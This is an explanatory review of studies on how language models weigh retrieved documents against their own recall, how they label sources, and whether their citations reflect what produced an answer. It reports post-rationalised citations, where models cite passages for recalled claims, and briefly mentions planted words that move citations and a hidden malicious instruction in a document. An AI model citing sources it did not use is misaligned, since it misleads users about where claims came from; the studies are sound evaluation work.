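The wording of a claim can strongly affect whether a model accepts it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims about the colours of familiar things. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the claims 90% of the time when they were worded as definite, as in "The grass is definitely purple", and 14% of the time when they were worded as unverified rumours. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the acceptance rate by only about one percentage point.

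Shih and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They found a pattern that separated authoritative prompts from doubtful ones and swapped its strength between the two prompts in each matching pair. This closed 68% of the gap in behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. So the models partly based their choice on how authoritative the claim sounded, which is sensible when one version is a rumour. But the effect was fragile. On questions about countries and US states, the gap between authoritative and doubtful claims shrank from 45–49 points to 6.5–12 points when the prompt contained some redundant sentences.

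Coherence also affects how likely models are to answer from the source. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. When they replaced the bare claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) that elaborated on it, the probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19 (range 0.01 to 0.57).

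But other changes to the prompt had effects just as large. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, adding 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same prose lowered that share by up to 38.8 points in the Ministral-3 family. Just rephrasing the question, such as by adding "Of course", changed how often models relied on recall by as much as 95 points. A result from a single prompt template may therefore reflect the template more than the model.

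We would also expect a model to answer from recall instead of the source more often when it has learned a fact well. Fouilhé and colleagues used the frequency of a country's name in ordinary text as a rough measure of how often it appeared in a model's training data. Of the 31 models, 17 answered from recall clearly more often for the more common countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, showed no such effect. It may have been trained on enough text to learn even obscure capitals well, though the frequency measure may also be a poor guide to what was in its training data.

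A user's claims are a third source, besides documents and the model's own recall. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic, along with claims from a user, a document or both. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, they estimated that a correct claim multiplied the odds of a right answer by 10.5 if it came from a document and by 7.9 if it came from a user. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The difference nearly vanished when the claims referred to the details of the question, so the source label mattered less when the text itself was convincing.

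Most of the models were bad at judging outside claims. On average, they kept 31% to 41% of their correct answers when a user or document asserted a wrong one, depending on the dataset and source. When they had been wrong, they accepted 78% to 90% of corrections. A model this easily swayed will do well when told to use the document and badly when told to ignore it, without necessarily understanding either instruction.

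### The three-regimes proposal

Earlier studies of memory-source conflicts seem to disagree about how stubborn models are. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts Longpre and colleagues' models, which kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, which switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. The paper argues that researchers have been comparing different situations, or regimes:

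- The model sees a lone document and a question. The coherence of the document matters most.
- The model's own answer and a conflicting document compete, for instance because the model has already answered. How firmly it knows the fact matters most.
- The prompt tells the model which source to use. That instruction matters most.

On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both gave models a single document, but the documents differed in quality. Longpre and colleagues swapped a single name, leaving a passage whose other details still fit the original, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written around the false answer. The account also covers studies with more than one passage, where a model may favour whichever of two passages agrees with its recall, but abandon its recalled answer when dozens of passages all support a different one.

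Jeripity Venkata tested the idea on five models with 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works. When given only a false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. These figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had already answered the question in an earlier turn. The rate then also depended on how well known the subject was. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects but 71.0% of those about popular ones. Three of the other models had similar gaps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always switched. For the closed models, putting "You said" and their answer in the same message as the false sentence had much less effect than having them answer in an earlier turn.

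These results support the distinction between giving a model only a document and giving it one after it has already answered, but they don't establish why the two cases differ. The model's earlier answer is part of its input, so it may be repeating that answer rather than recalling the fact again. The effect of popularity suggests that recall does play a part, but a model may also give less confident first answers about obscure subjects, and those would be easier to abandon.

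The explanation for lone documents is weaker. Every false document in these experiments was a single assertive sentence, so the paper never tested coherence. Fouilhé and colleagues' results lend the explanation some support, but they also found large effects from irrelevant prose and from phrasing, which it does not cover. For many of their models, familiarity with the fact mattered even with a lone claim. It also mattered in Jeripity Venkata's own test of Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the document on 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones. Absurd claims accounted for some of the cases where the model did not follow the document, such as a claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the US senator Rand Paul. The studies by Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues were also three years apart and used different models, which could explain much of the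 gap between their results.

The proposal also doesn't predict how well an instruction will work. Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Jeripity Venkata all told models to use only the document, and found very different rates of compliance. Sorting studies by regime removes some unfair comparisons, but results still differ within the same regime.

### "Use the document" or "ignore the document"?

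Jeripity Venkata also compared the two instructions on 100 PopQA questions, using the same false sentence for each question under both instructions. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document.

| Model | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge | Own knowledge, as a share of all 100 questions |
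|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% | 63% |

The first two columns of percentages leave out responses that matched neither the document's answer nor the model's own. The last column includes them, using the paper's breakdown by popularity. It implies that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave neither answer on about half the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about a third. These models nearly always avoided the document's answer when told to, but they gave the answer the test counted as their own less often than the headline figures suggest.

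All five models followed the instruction to use the document more reliably than the opposite instruction, but the gap was wide only for the two open models. Lack of knowledge may explain part of the gap, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little besides the document to answer from. Without any document, DeepSeek V3 answered only 39.6% of the larger question set correctly. But lack of knowledge can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 46.2% correctly and still did well at ignoring the document when told to. Even on popular subjects, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 27% of the time and DeepSeek V3 39% of the time.

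GPT-5.2 did much worse in Sun and colleagues' study, giving its own answer only 33.7% of the time when told to ignore a plausible passage. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but its test was also easier. The false text was one sentence instead of a passage, the prompt warned of errors, and most of the questions were about simple facts, such as who directed a film. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which real texts disagree. A model that changes its answer to such a question has broken the instruction, but the change may be justified.

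Sun and colleagues' figures also suggest that whether models find it easier to use or ignore a passage depends on how plausible it is. For all five open models, a plausible contradiction lowered scores more under "ignore the passage" than under "use the passage". An implausible one lowered scores more under "use the passage" for GPT-5.2 and every open model except OLMo2-7B. This fits Google's warning about the fictional crabs.

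Small models are still poor at ignoring the text they are given. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, to answer only from its own knowledge, the share of correct answers it kept when shown a wrong claim rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, so it still abandoned more than four in ten. It also accepted correct outside claims as readily as before. They count this as a benefit, and it does help accuracy, but using those claims at all went against the instruction.

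For short, simple facts, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can follow either instruction, while Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 reliably follow only "use the document". There is less evidence on longer passages and disputed questions, and GPT-5.2 did poorly on them. None of these comparisons includes the newest models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare and check their questions, but did not test either.

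## Can a model label each claim as sourced or recalled?

A model could use both a document and its own recall, and label which claims came from each. It could give a separate answer from each, or tag each sentence of a longer answer. Models can produce both formats, but researchers have rarely checked whether the labels match where the claims came from.

### Two answers to one question

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from recall. They turned questions from Natural Questions into up to four training examples each. One question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania:

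| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine borders seven countries, including Romania and Belarus | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| An unrelated passage about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

They tested the 11-billion-parameter version on 1,365 questions. The two answers should differ when the passage has been altered, and they were identical only 18.5% of the time. Both kinds of unusual example were necessary in training. That figure rose to 99.7% when the training left out altered passages, and to 92.5% when it left out the empty and unrelated ones.

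The model's answers from the passage were correct 84.9% of the time on altered passages. Its answers from recall were less trustworthy. They should not depend on the passage, but 31.1% were correct with no passage, 44.7% with an altered passage and 74.9% with the original. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model picked up hints from the altered passages. The Brazil passage, for example, still lists Ukraine's neighbours. In another example, when asked about "the guy" on a reality show, the model gave Scott Disick as its recalled answer when the passage named one man and Kanye West when it named another.

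With the original passage, the model usually repeated the passage's answer as its recalled one, as it was trained to do. If the output gives Ukraine as both answers, a reader could think two sources agree, when the model might not have known the answer without the passage. A developer can avoid this by asking the question in a separate run with no document, which requires an extra call.

### Asking for both answers in a prompt

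Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tried to get both answers by prompting alone. They asked GPT-3.5 for 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects, then altered names, dates or numbers in what it wrote to create passages that contradicted its own account. They set three tasks.

The first task was to detect whether a passage conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 detected only 14.4% of the conflicts, with almost no false alarms. Prompting it to write out its stored knowledge and check the passage sentence by sentence raised this to 72.8%, with more false alarms.

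The second task was to locate the conflict by judging whether it affected the answer to a particular question. GPT-3.5 caught 15.1% of these cases with a plain prompt and 47.4% with the prompt that scored best overall.

The third was to give both answers. The plain prompt was "Answer the question based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively." GPT-3.5 got both right 3.1% of the time, mostly because it gave only one answer. The best prompt, which used words such as "solely" and "disregard" to separate the two sources and repeated the question between answers, raised this to 56.9%. GPT-4 went from 5.7% with the plain prompt to 60.4% with two worked examples, and to 65.6% when it first wrote out relevant knowledge. Since two examples helped so much, GPT-4 probably failed with the plain prompt mainly by not producing the requested format.

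Wang and colleagues counted a recalled answer as right if it matched what the model said without the passage, even if the answer was false. This is the right standard for testing whether a model correctly labels where a claim came from. By this standard, GPT-4 failed to report one or both sources accurately about a third of the time, even with the best prompt.

These models are several generations old, and published replications on newer ones are hard to find. Sun and colleagues tested newer models on each kind of answer separately and found that contradictions made both kinds less accurate.

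### Four categories for a sentence

A longer answer needs labels on individual sentences, and some sentences are neither sourced nor recalled. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, use four categories:

- **Query:** the sentence repeats or rephrases the user's question.
- **Retrieval:** the retrieved passages support all or part of the sentence.
- **Response:** the sentence follows from earlier sentences in the answer, as a calculation might.
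- **Model:** the content comes from none of these, so the annotators credit it to the model's own knowledge.

The categories help with grading citations, because a sentence that only repeats the question should not lose marks for lacking a citation. They also help with the earlier merger example, where "four years and three months" belongs under "response" if the answer has already given the chief executive's start date and the closing date.

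Human annotators, not the models, labelled the sentences in 1,200 answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. They put 87.0% of sentences under "retrieval", 9.3% under "response", 3.1% under "model" and 0.6% under "query".

The 3.1% does not measure how often models rely on recall. The prompt had told them to use only the passages, and the annotators could choose "model" only if the content was not in the passages, the question or the rest of the answer, and could not reasonably be inferred from them. If a model recalled that Paris is the capital of France and a passage contained the same fact, the annotators would label the sentence "retrieval". The label therefore shows whether the available text supports a sentence, not whether the model recalled it. The annotators may have agreed almost perfectly because they only had to compare texts. The "model" category also includes connecting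 phrases with no factual content, so it doesn't count only recalled facts.

### One sentence with two origins

Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence that contrasts a network hub, which repeats whatever it receives, with a switch, which can recognise and route traffic. The sentence cites passage 1, which covers the hub but not the switch. Suppose the model took the description of the hub from the passage and the description of the switch from recall.

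| Labelling rule | Label | What the reader would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One of two labels per sentence | "From source" | The switch half came from recall |
| One of two labels per sentence | "From memory" | The passage supports the hub half |
| CiteEval's rule for mixed sentences | Retrieval | The switch half came from recall |
| Passage 1 plus a special citation, 0, for unsupported facts | [1][0] | Which half is which |
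| A label on each half | Hub [1], switch "from memory" | Little, though the comparison depends on both halves |

Without the citation, the claim about the hub looks unsupported, but with it, readers may trust the claim about the switch too. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that no citation could get this sentence the top rating. Labelling each claim separately works much better, but the model has to notice that the sentence contains two. A prompt that asks for a label "after every claim" requires the model to make that distinction, unlike one that asks for a label after every sentence.

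### How the source was used

A citation also does not tell the reader whether the model copied a passage or drew a conclusion from it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, have the model follow each sentence with the source document, the exact source sentence and one of three relations:

- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source or paraphrases it closely.
- **Compression:** the answer summarises information from one or more source sentences.
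- **Inference:** the answer states a conclusion that the source logically supports.

With these labels, the merger calculation would be marked as an inference from two dates, so a reader would know to check the arithmetic. But all three labels require a source. The scheme has no label for recall, so a model that recalled a fact would have to leave it unlabelled or attach a passage it hadn't used.

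Models followed the labeling format much more reliably than they chose the correct labels. GPT-5 followed the format in 99.85% of its answers but scored only 17.9 out of 100 on the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time and scored 42.9. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 32.5 to 51.2. Models did much better on quotation than on compression or inference.

The document, sentence and relation must all match those in a reference answer, so a model that made different but well-sourced points could score badly. This may have hurt GPT-5, whose wording overlapped less with the reference answers than most other models' did. When only the document had to match, the trained model scored 92.4, so most of its errors were in choosing the exact sentence or relation. A program that checked only the format would have missed nearly all of these errors.

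### Whether labels reach the final answer

In a research system with several agents, one model may read the sources and another may write the answer from its summary, so the summary has to keep the labels. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested this in *LaunderBench* with labels for whether a source had first-hand evidence or was repeating someone else. All the claims were fictional, so the models could not recall the answers. In one case, several pages give 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, but all of them trace back to a guess in one anonymous forum post.

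In the first test, twelve models read chains of reports up to six steps long, in which a witness tells one source, who tells another, and so on. The models had to label each source as direct observation, testimony or hearsay. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors. GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand even when the prompt stated who had told whom.

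They then tested whether four older OpenAI models kept such judgments when writing an answer. Each model judged 100 cases like Veramoor's and later answered from its own summary, without seeing the pages again. The table shows how many cases each model correctly judged to have a weak or circular origin, and how many answers still presented the claim as established.

| Model | Judged weak or circular | Established: summary only | Established: summary and own label | Established: summary and Claude Opus 4.8's label |
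|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified nearly all the weak origins, but this rarely affected its answers unless the label accompanied the summary. With labels from Opus, the models also accepted all 384 well-supported claims in a comparison set, so the labels had not simply made them more likely to reject any claim.

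The answering models followed even incorrect labels. When a weaker model mislabelled weak claims as independently supported, the answering models presented 159 of 164 as established. Preserving labels can therefore spread mistakes as well as prevent them. Jiao and colleagues tested only one claim at a time, so it is unclear whether labels would stay attached to the right claims in a long report.

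They added the label to a finished summary, so the summarising model could not drop it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested models that had to compress the label too. The notes gave a claim's source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and the model shortened eight notes to a total of 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification 30.3% of the time with fields and 14.4% with asides. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the asides longer did not help. The word limits were deliberately severe. With more room, the strongest model in an earlier round kept the qualification every time in both formats.

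### Information about sources that models do not mention

Developers can also attach information about the source to each retrieved passage. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, added web addresses, extraction dates and the number of times someone had verified each fact. This raised the average score of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. About 40% of the gain came from removing a distracting ID field at the same time. Scores fell slightly on two other benchmarks.

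Despite the gain, GPT-4.1-mini referred to the source information in 0% of its written reasoning, and in only 3% when told to cite where each claim came from. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that credible source names may make a model abstain less and fill more gaps from recall. If they are right, adding source information could produce more unlabelled recall.

The 3% figure concerns models' reasoning when source information sat in data fields alongside dates and confidence scores. It does not show that models ignore requests for citations. When Xu and colleagues asked for passage numbers in brackets, GPT-4o left only about 20% of its sentences uncited, and some of those did not need a citation.

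### Tags for recalled claims

None of these studies prompted a model to write "from memory" after each recalled claim and checked whether the tags were right. Xu and colleagues mention a "[P]" tag, for parametric knowledge, only as an idea for future work. The closest studies train the model, label its sentences afterwards, or use labels that always point to a source.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models without such an instruction. They gave the models documents containing an error that the models could identify in a multiple-choice test. One document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest, and the user asked for help adding that procedure to a hospital protocol. Another model judged whether each response made clear what came from the document and what came from the responding model.

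The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their responses were clearest about origin when the document was a social media post, less clear when it was an encyclopaedia-style article, and least clear when it was a formal paper. The more formal documents were also longer and more detailed, so formality may not be the cause. All five models were clearer about origin in their responses than in their reasoning, so a developer would not find better labels by reading the reasoning. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt and leave open how much one would help.

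The edited documents that Abbas and colleagues used to check citations could also be used to test "from memory" tags. If the document gives Tokyo as the capital of France, a model that answers "Tokyo" should cite the document, and one that answers "Paris" should tag the answer "from memory". The tester would count both recalled claims labelled as sourced and sourced claims labelled as recalled, since a model could avoid the first error by tagging everything "from memory".

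## When an answer cites a passage, did the passage produce it?

Most assistants do not tag recalled claims, so a citation is usually the only sign of where a claim came from, and it is unreliable. In one set of tests on six small open models, 1% to 16% of the claims that the testers could classify came from recall, and the models cited passages for those claims about as often as for the others. The best automatic detector in those tests raised more false alarms than correct warnings.

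### Right for the wrong reason

A post-rationalised citation is one that a model attaches to a claim it recalled. The cited passage may or may not support the claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One retrieved document states this, and another mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that recalled the answer might cite the first document because it matches the answer, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who opened the cited document would see a problem only with the second citation.

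Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them after finishing the answer, as Anthropic's research product does. A model that writes its citations along with the answer can cite what it used, but isn't guaranteed to.

### A few planted words can move a citation

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages. After it answered, they added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites what it used should have no reason to cite the altered passage.

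Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Because the passages were altered to attract citations, these rates do not measure how often the model post-rationalises in ordinary use.

The 55% figure also has no baseline, and it needs one because a model that has already cited a passage for one sentence will probably cite it again whether or not anyone adds words to it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and worked out the citation rate without planted words. For passages already cited elsewhere, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because they had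 picked those passages for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the planted words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, though three of the four samples were small.

Planting words in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited gives a cleaner test, because the model cited none of these passages before the change. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

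They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations about as often as the original model. R-Search did so slightly more often on all four sets, but the difference was clear only on the web pages, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The agents' training rewarded correct answers but not citations, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. The test gave the agents fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

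Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that has to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from, since the model may well have read "Heath Ledger" in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. So a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but that alone doesn't show that the model answered from recall.

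### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find out what triggers a citation. Their prompt let the model answer from its own knowledge if the document was irrelevant, and it included a provenance rule: "Never cite information you didn't get from the document." Each question ran twice. In one run the document was relevant, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was an unrelated sentence of the same shape.

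They then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying a single activation into the irrelevant run raises the preference to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5, which means the activation restored half of the difference.

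One influential location was the word "Uganda" in the question, where swapping the activation was enough to restore or break the citation even though the question was identical in both runs. van Dort and Heuss infer that early layers mark "Uganda" as a name that also appears in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites the document. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive. They conclude that citing depends heavily on matching names and can run in parallel with answering. On this account, a model can post-rationalise without deliberately searching for support, because it recalls Kampala and adds a citation when the document mentions Uganda.

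Strengthening some of these parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Weakening others to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

The evidence for two parallel processes is incomplete. van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly on single-fact questions with one document, and did not trace how the model produced its answers, so citing and answering may share more processing than they found. A matching name is also a reasonable sign that a document is relevant. Citations based on matching names look sound because the document usually does support the answer.

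### Changing the fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested where the claim came from rather than how the citation behaved. They used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for longer answers, with five retrieved passages each. They applied the counterfactual substitution described earlier to numbers, mostly years. When asked who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned that the film dates from 1977. After a program changed 1977 to 1952 throughout the passages, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages, so the year counted as recalled.

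On another question, passages edited to date the first iPhone to 1967 led the same model to write that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The date is obviously wrong, but the citation correctly identifies the source of the year.

| Model | Classified claims | From recall | Recalled claims with a citation | Sourced claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
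| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often left out citations. The other four attached citations to 89% to 100% of their recalled claims, so a citation was almost no help in judging whether a claim came from the passages.

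The larger Qwen models relied on recall more often. The difference between the smallest models and the 14B model is clear, but the figures for 3B, 7B and 14B are close enough that chance could explain their order. The trend makes sense because larger models have more to recall. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B relied on recall almost twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, and more often than the 14B Qwen model, which is nearly twice its size.

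As mentioned earlier, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose as the planted date moved further from the truth. The same happened with Qwen2.5-14B, though less steeply:

| Distance of the false year from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard setting) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they treat the smallest distance as the closest to a measure of provenance. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also depended on the prompt. It was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

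*MemoReason* (2026) tested a different kind of edit, rewriting documents with fictitious details. It reports that when OLMo-3-7B-Think answered incorrectly on these documents, it gave the original, memorised answer only about 1% of the time. That figure is a share of wrong answers, not of all claims, so it is not directly comparable, but it is another reason not to treat any single percentage as a fixed property of a model.

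### When the model objects to the passage

In 140 cases, a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the planted number and the one it recalled, and objected that the source looked wrong. The test had not allowed for this kind of answer. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model repeated the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error, though nobody had asked it to look for errors. Llama-3.1-8B responded this way five times, Qwen2.5-7B once, and the three smallest models never.

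Impossible dates explain only some of the objections. About a fifth concerned 2029, the latest year the program could plant. The rest concerned ordinary years that only the model's own knowledge contradicted. When the false years were two to five years off, Qwen2.5-14B still objected 43 times.

Abbas and colleagues count these claims as sourced because the answers repeat the planted number. Without them, Qwen2.5-14B's recall rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Either choice is defensible, but labeling each claim as either sourced or recalled does not suit an answer that reports both numbers and explains the disagreement.

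### What the rates leave out

An early version of the test roughly doubled most of the rates because it changed numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. The test counted the answer "2016" as recall, even though the model could have copied it from the title. People found the mistake by labelling a sample without seeing the automatic labels. It caused 15 of their 18 disagreements with the program. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Any substitution test that leaves the old fact visible somewhere will make the same error.

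Three annotators later judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B under the corrected test. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was "sourced" but the annotators thought the claim came from recall, mostly because the answer included an objection to the passage. By their standard, the published rate for that model is too low.

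The results cover only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of ASQA answers had such a claim, compared with 16.5% and 21.8% of answers in two other datasets, which together yielded only seven recalled claims. The program also discarded 19% to 24% of cases because it could not classify the new answer, and nobody knows whether those cases resemble the rest.

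All six models date from 2024, and none is a closed frontier model. The detectors described below need word-by-word probabilities, which companies generally do not release for closed frontier models. The substitution requires only editing the passages and asking again, so a tester could run it on a closed model that accepts supplied documents. The closest evidence comes from a different task. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven frontier models did little or no better than chance at stating whether a user's suggestion had changed their answer.

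### Why citation checkers miss recalled claims

The standard automatic check uses an entailment model to estimate whether the cited passage implies the claim, and flags the citation if it does not. Abbas and colleagues tried this on the answers to their edited passages. They measured AUROC, the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen recalled claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sourced one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their main entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six language models, and three other entailment models did no better overall.

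They attribute this to post-rationalisation, since a passage chosen to agree with a claim will pass a test of support. That is true of ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain these scores, because the edited passages contradicted the recalled claims. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed number for none of the 35 recalled claims and 96.5% of the sourced ones, so a simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models failed because they gave too little weight to one wrong number in a passage on the right subject. The experiment shows a weakness in these checkers, in addition to the limit that applies to any check of a claim against a page.

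Some papers infer where an answer came from by measuring how well the cited text supports it. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.417 out of 1 for "citation faithfulness" in scientific question answering and concludes that the model answered mostly from pre-trained knowledge. But a low score on this measure shows only that the cited text doesn't support many of the claims. The model may have relied on recall, but it could also have misread the passage or cited the wrong one.

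### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

Another approach is to remove passages and see whether the answer becomes less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to score each sentence. It deletes random sets of sentences from the input, records how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a simple formula that predicts this probability based on which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds of deletion were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

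ContextCite is good at finding text that influences an answer. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expected it to attribute a recalled statement to no part of the input. But when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507 at separating recalled from sourced claims, which is no better than chance. Deleting a sentence may have little effect because the model never used it, another passage contains the same fact, or the model could have recalled the fact anyway.

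In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found a similar weakness in ContextCite and three related methods on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They trained the models on certain texts, then mixed passages from those texts with unfamiliar ones. The methods were close to chance at telling the two apart, with a best result of 52%. Even a perfect result would not have shown where an answer came from, because a model can copy from a passage that it also saw in training.

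Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims. The table gives average scores over the six models.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictions at the disputed number, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Predictions over the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

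The best methods compare only the probability of the number in question with and without the passages. Suppose the model gives 1977 a probability of 90% without the passages and 95% with them. The passages added little, which suggests recall. If the probability rises from 5% to 95%, the passages almost certainly supplied the year. Averaging over a whole sentence weakens this signal, since most of the words are not in dispute. In practice, a detector would also have to check every number in the answer, because the doubtful one isn't known in advance. Doing so lowered the score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

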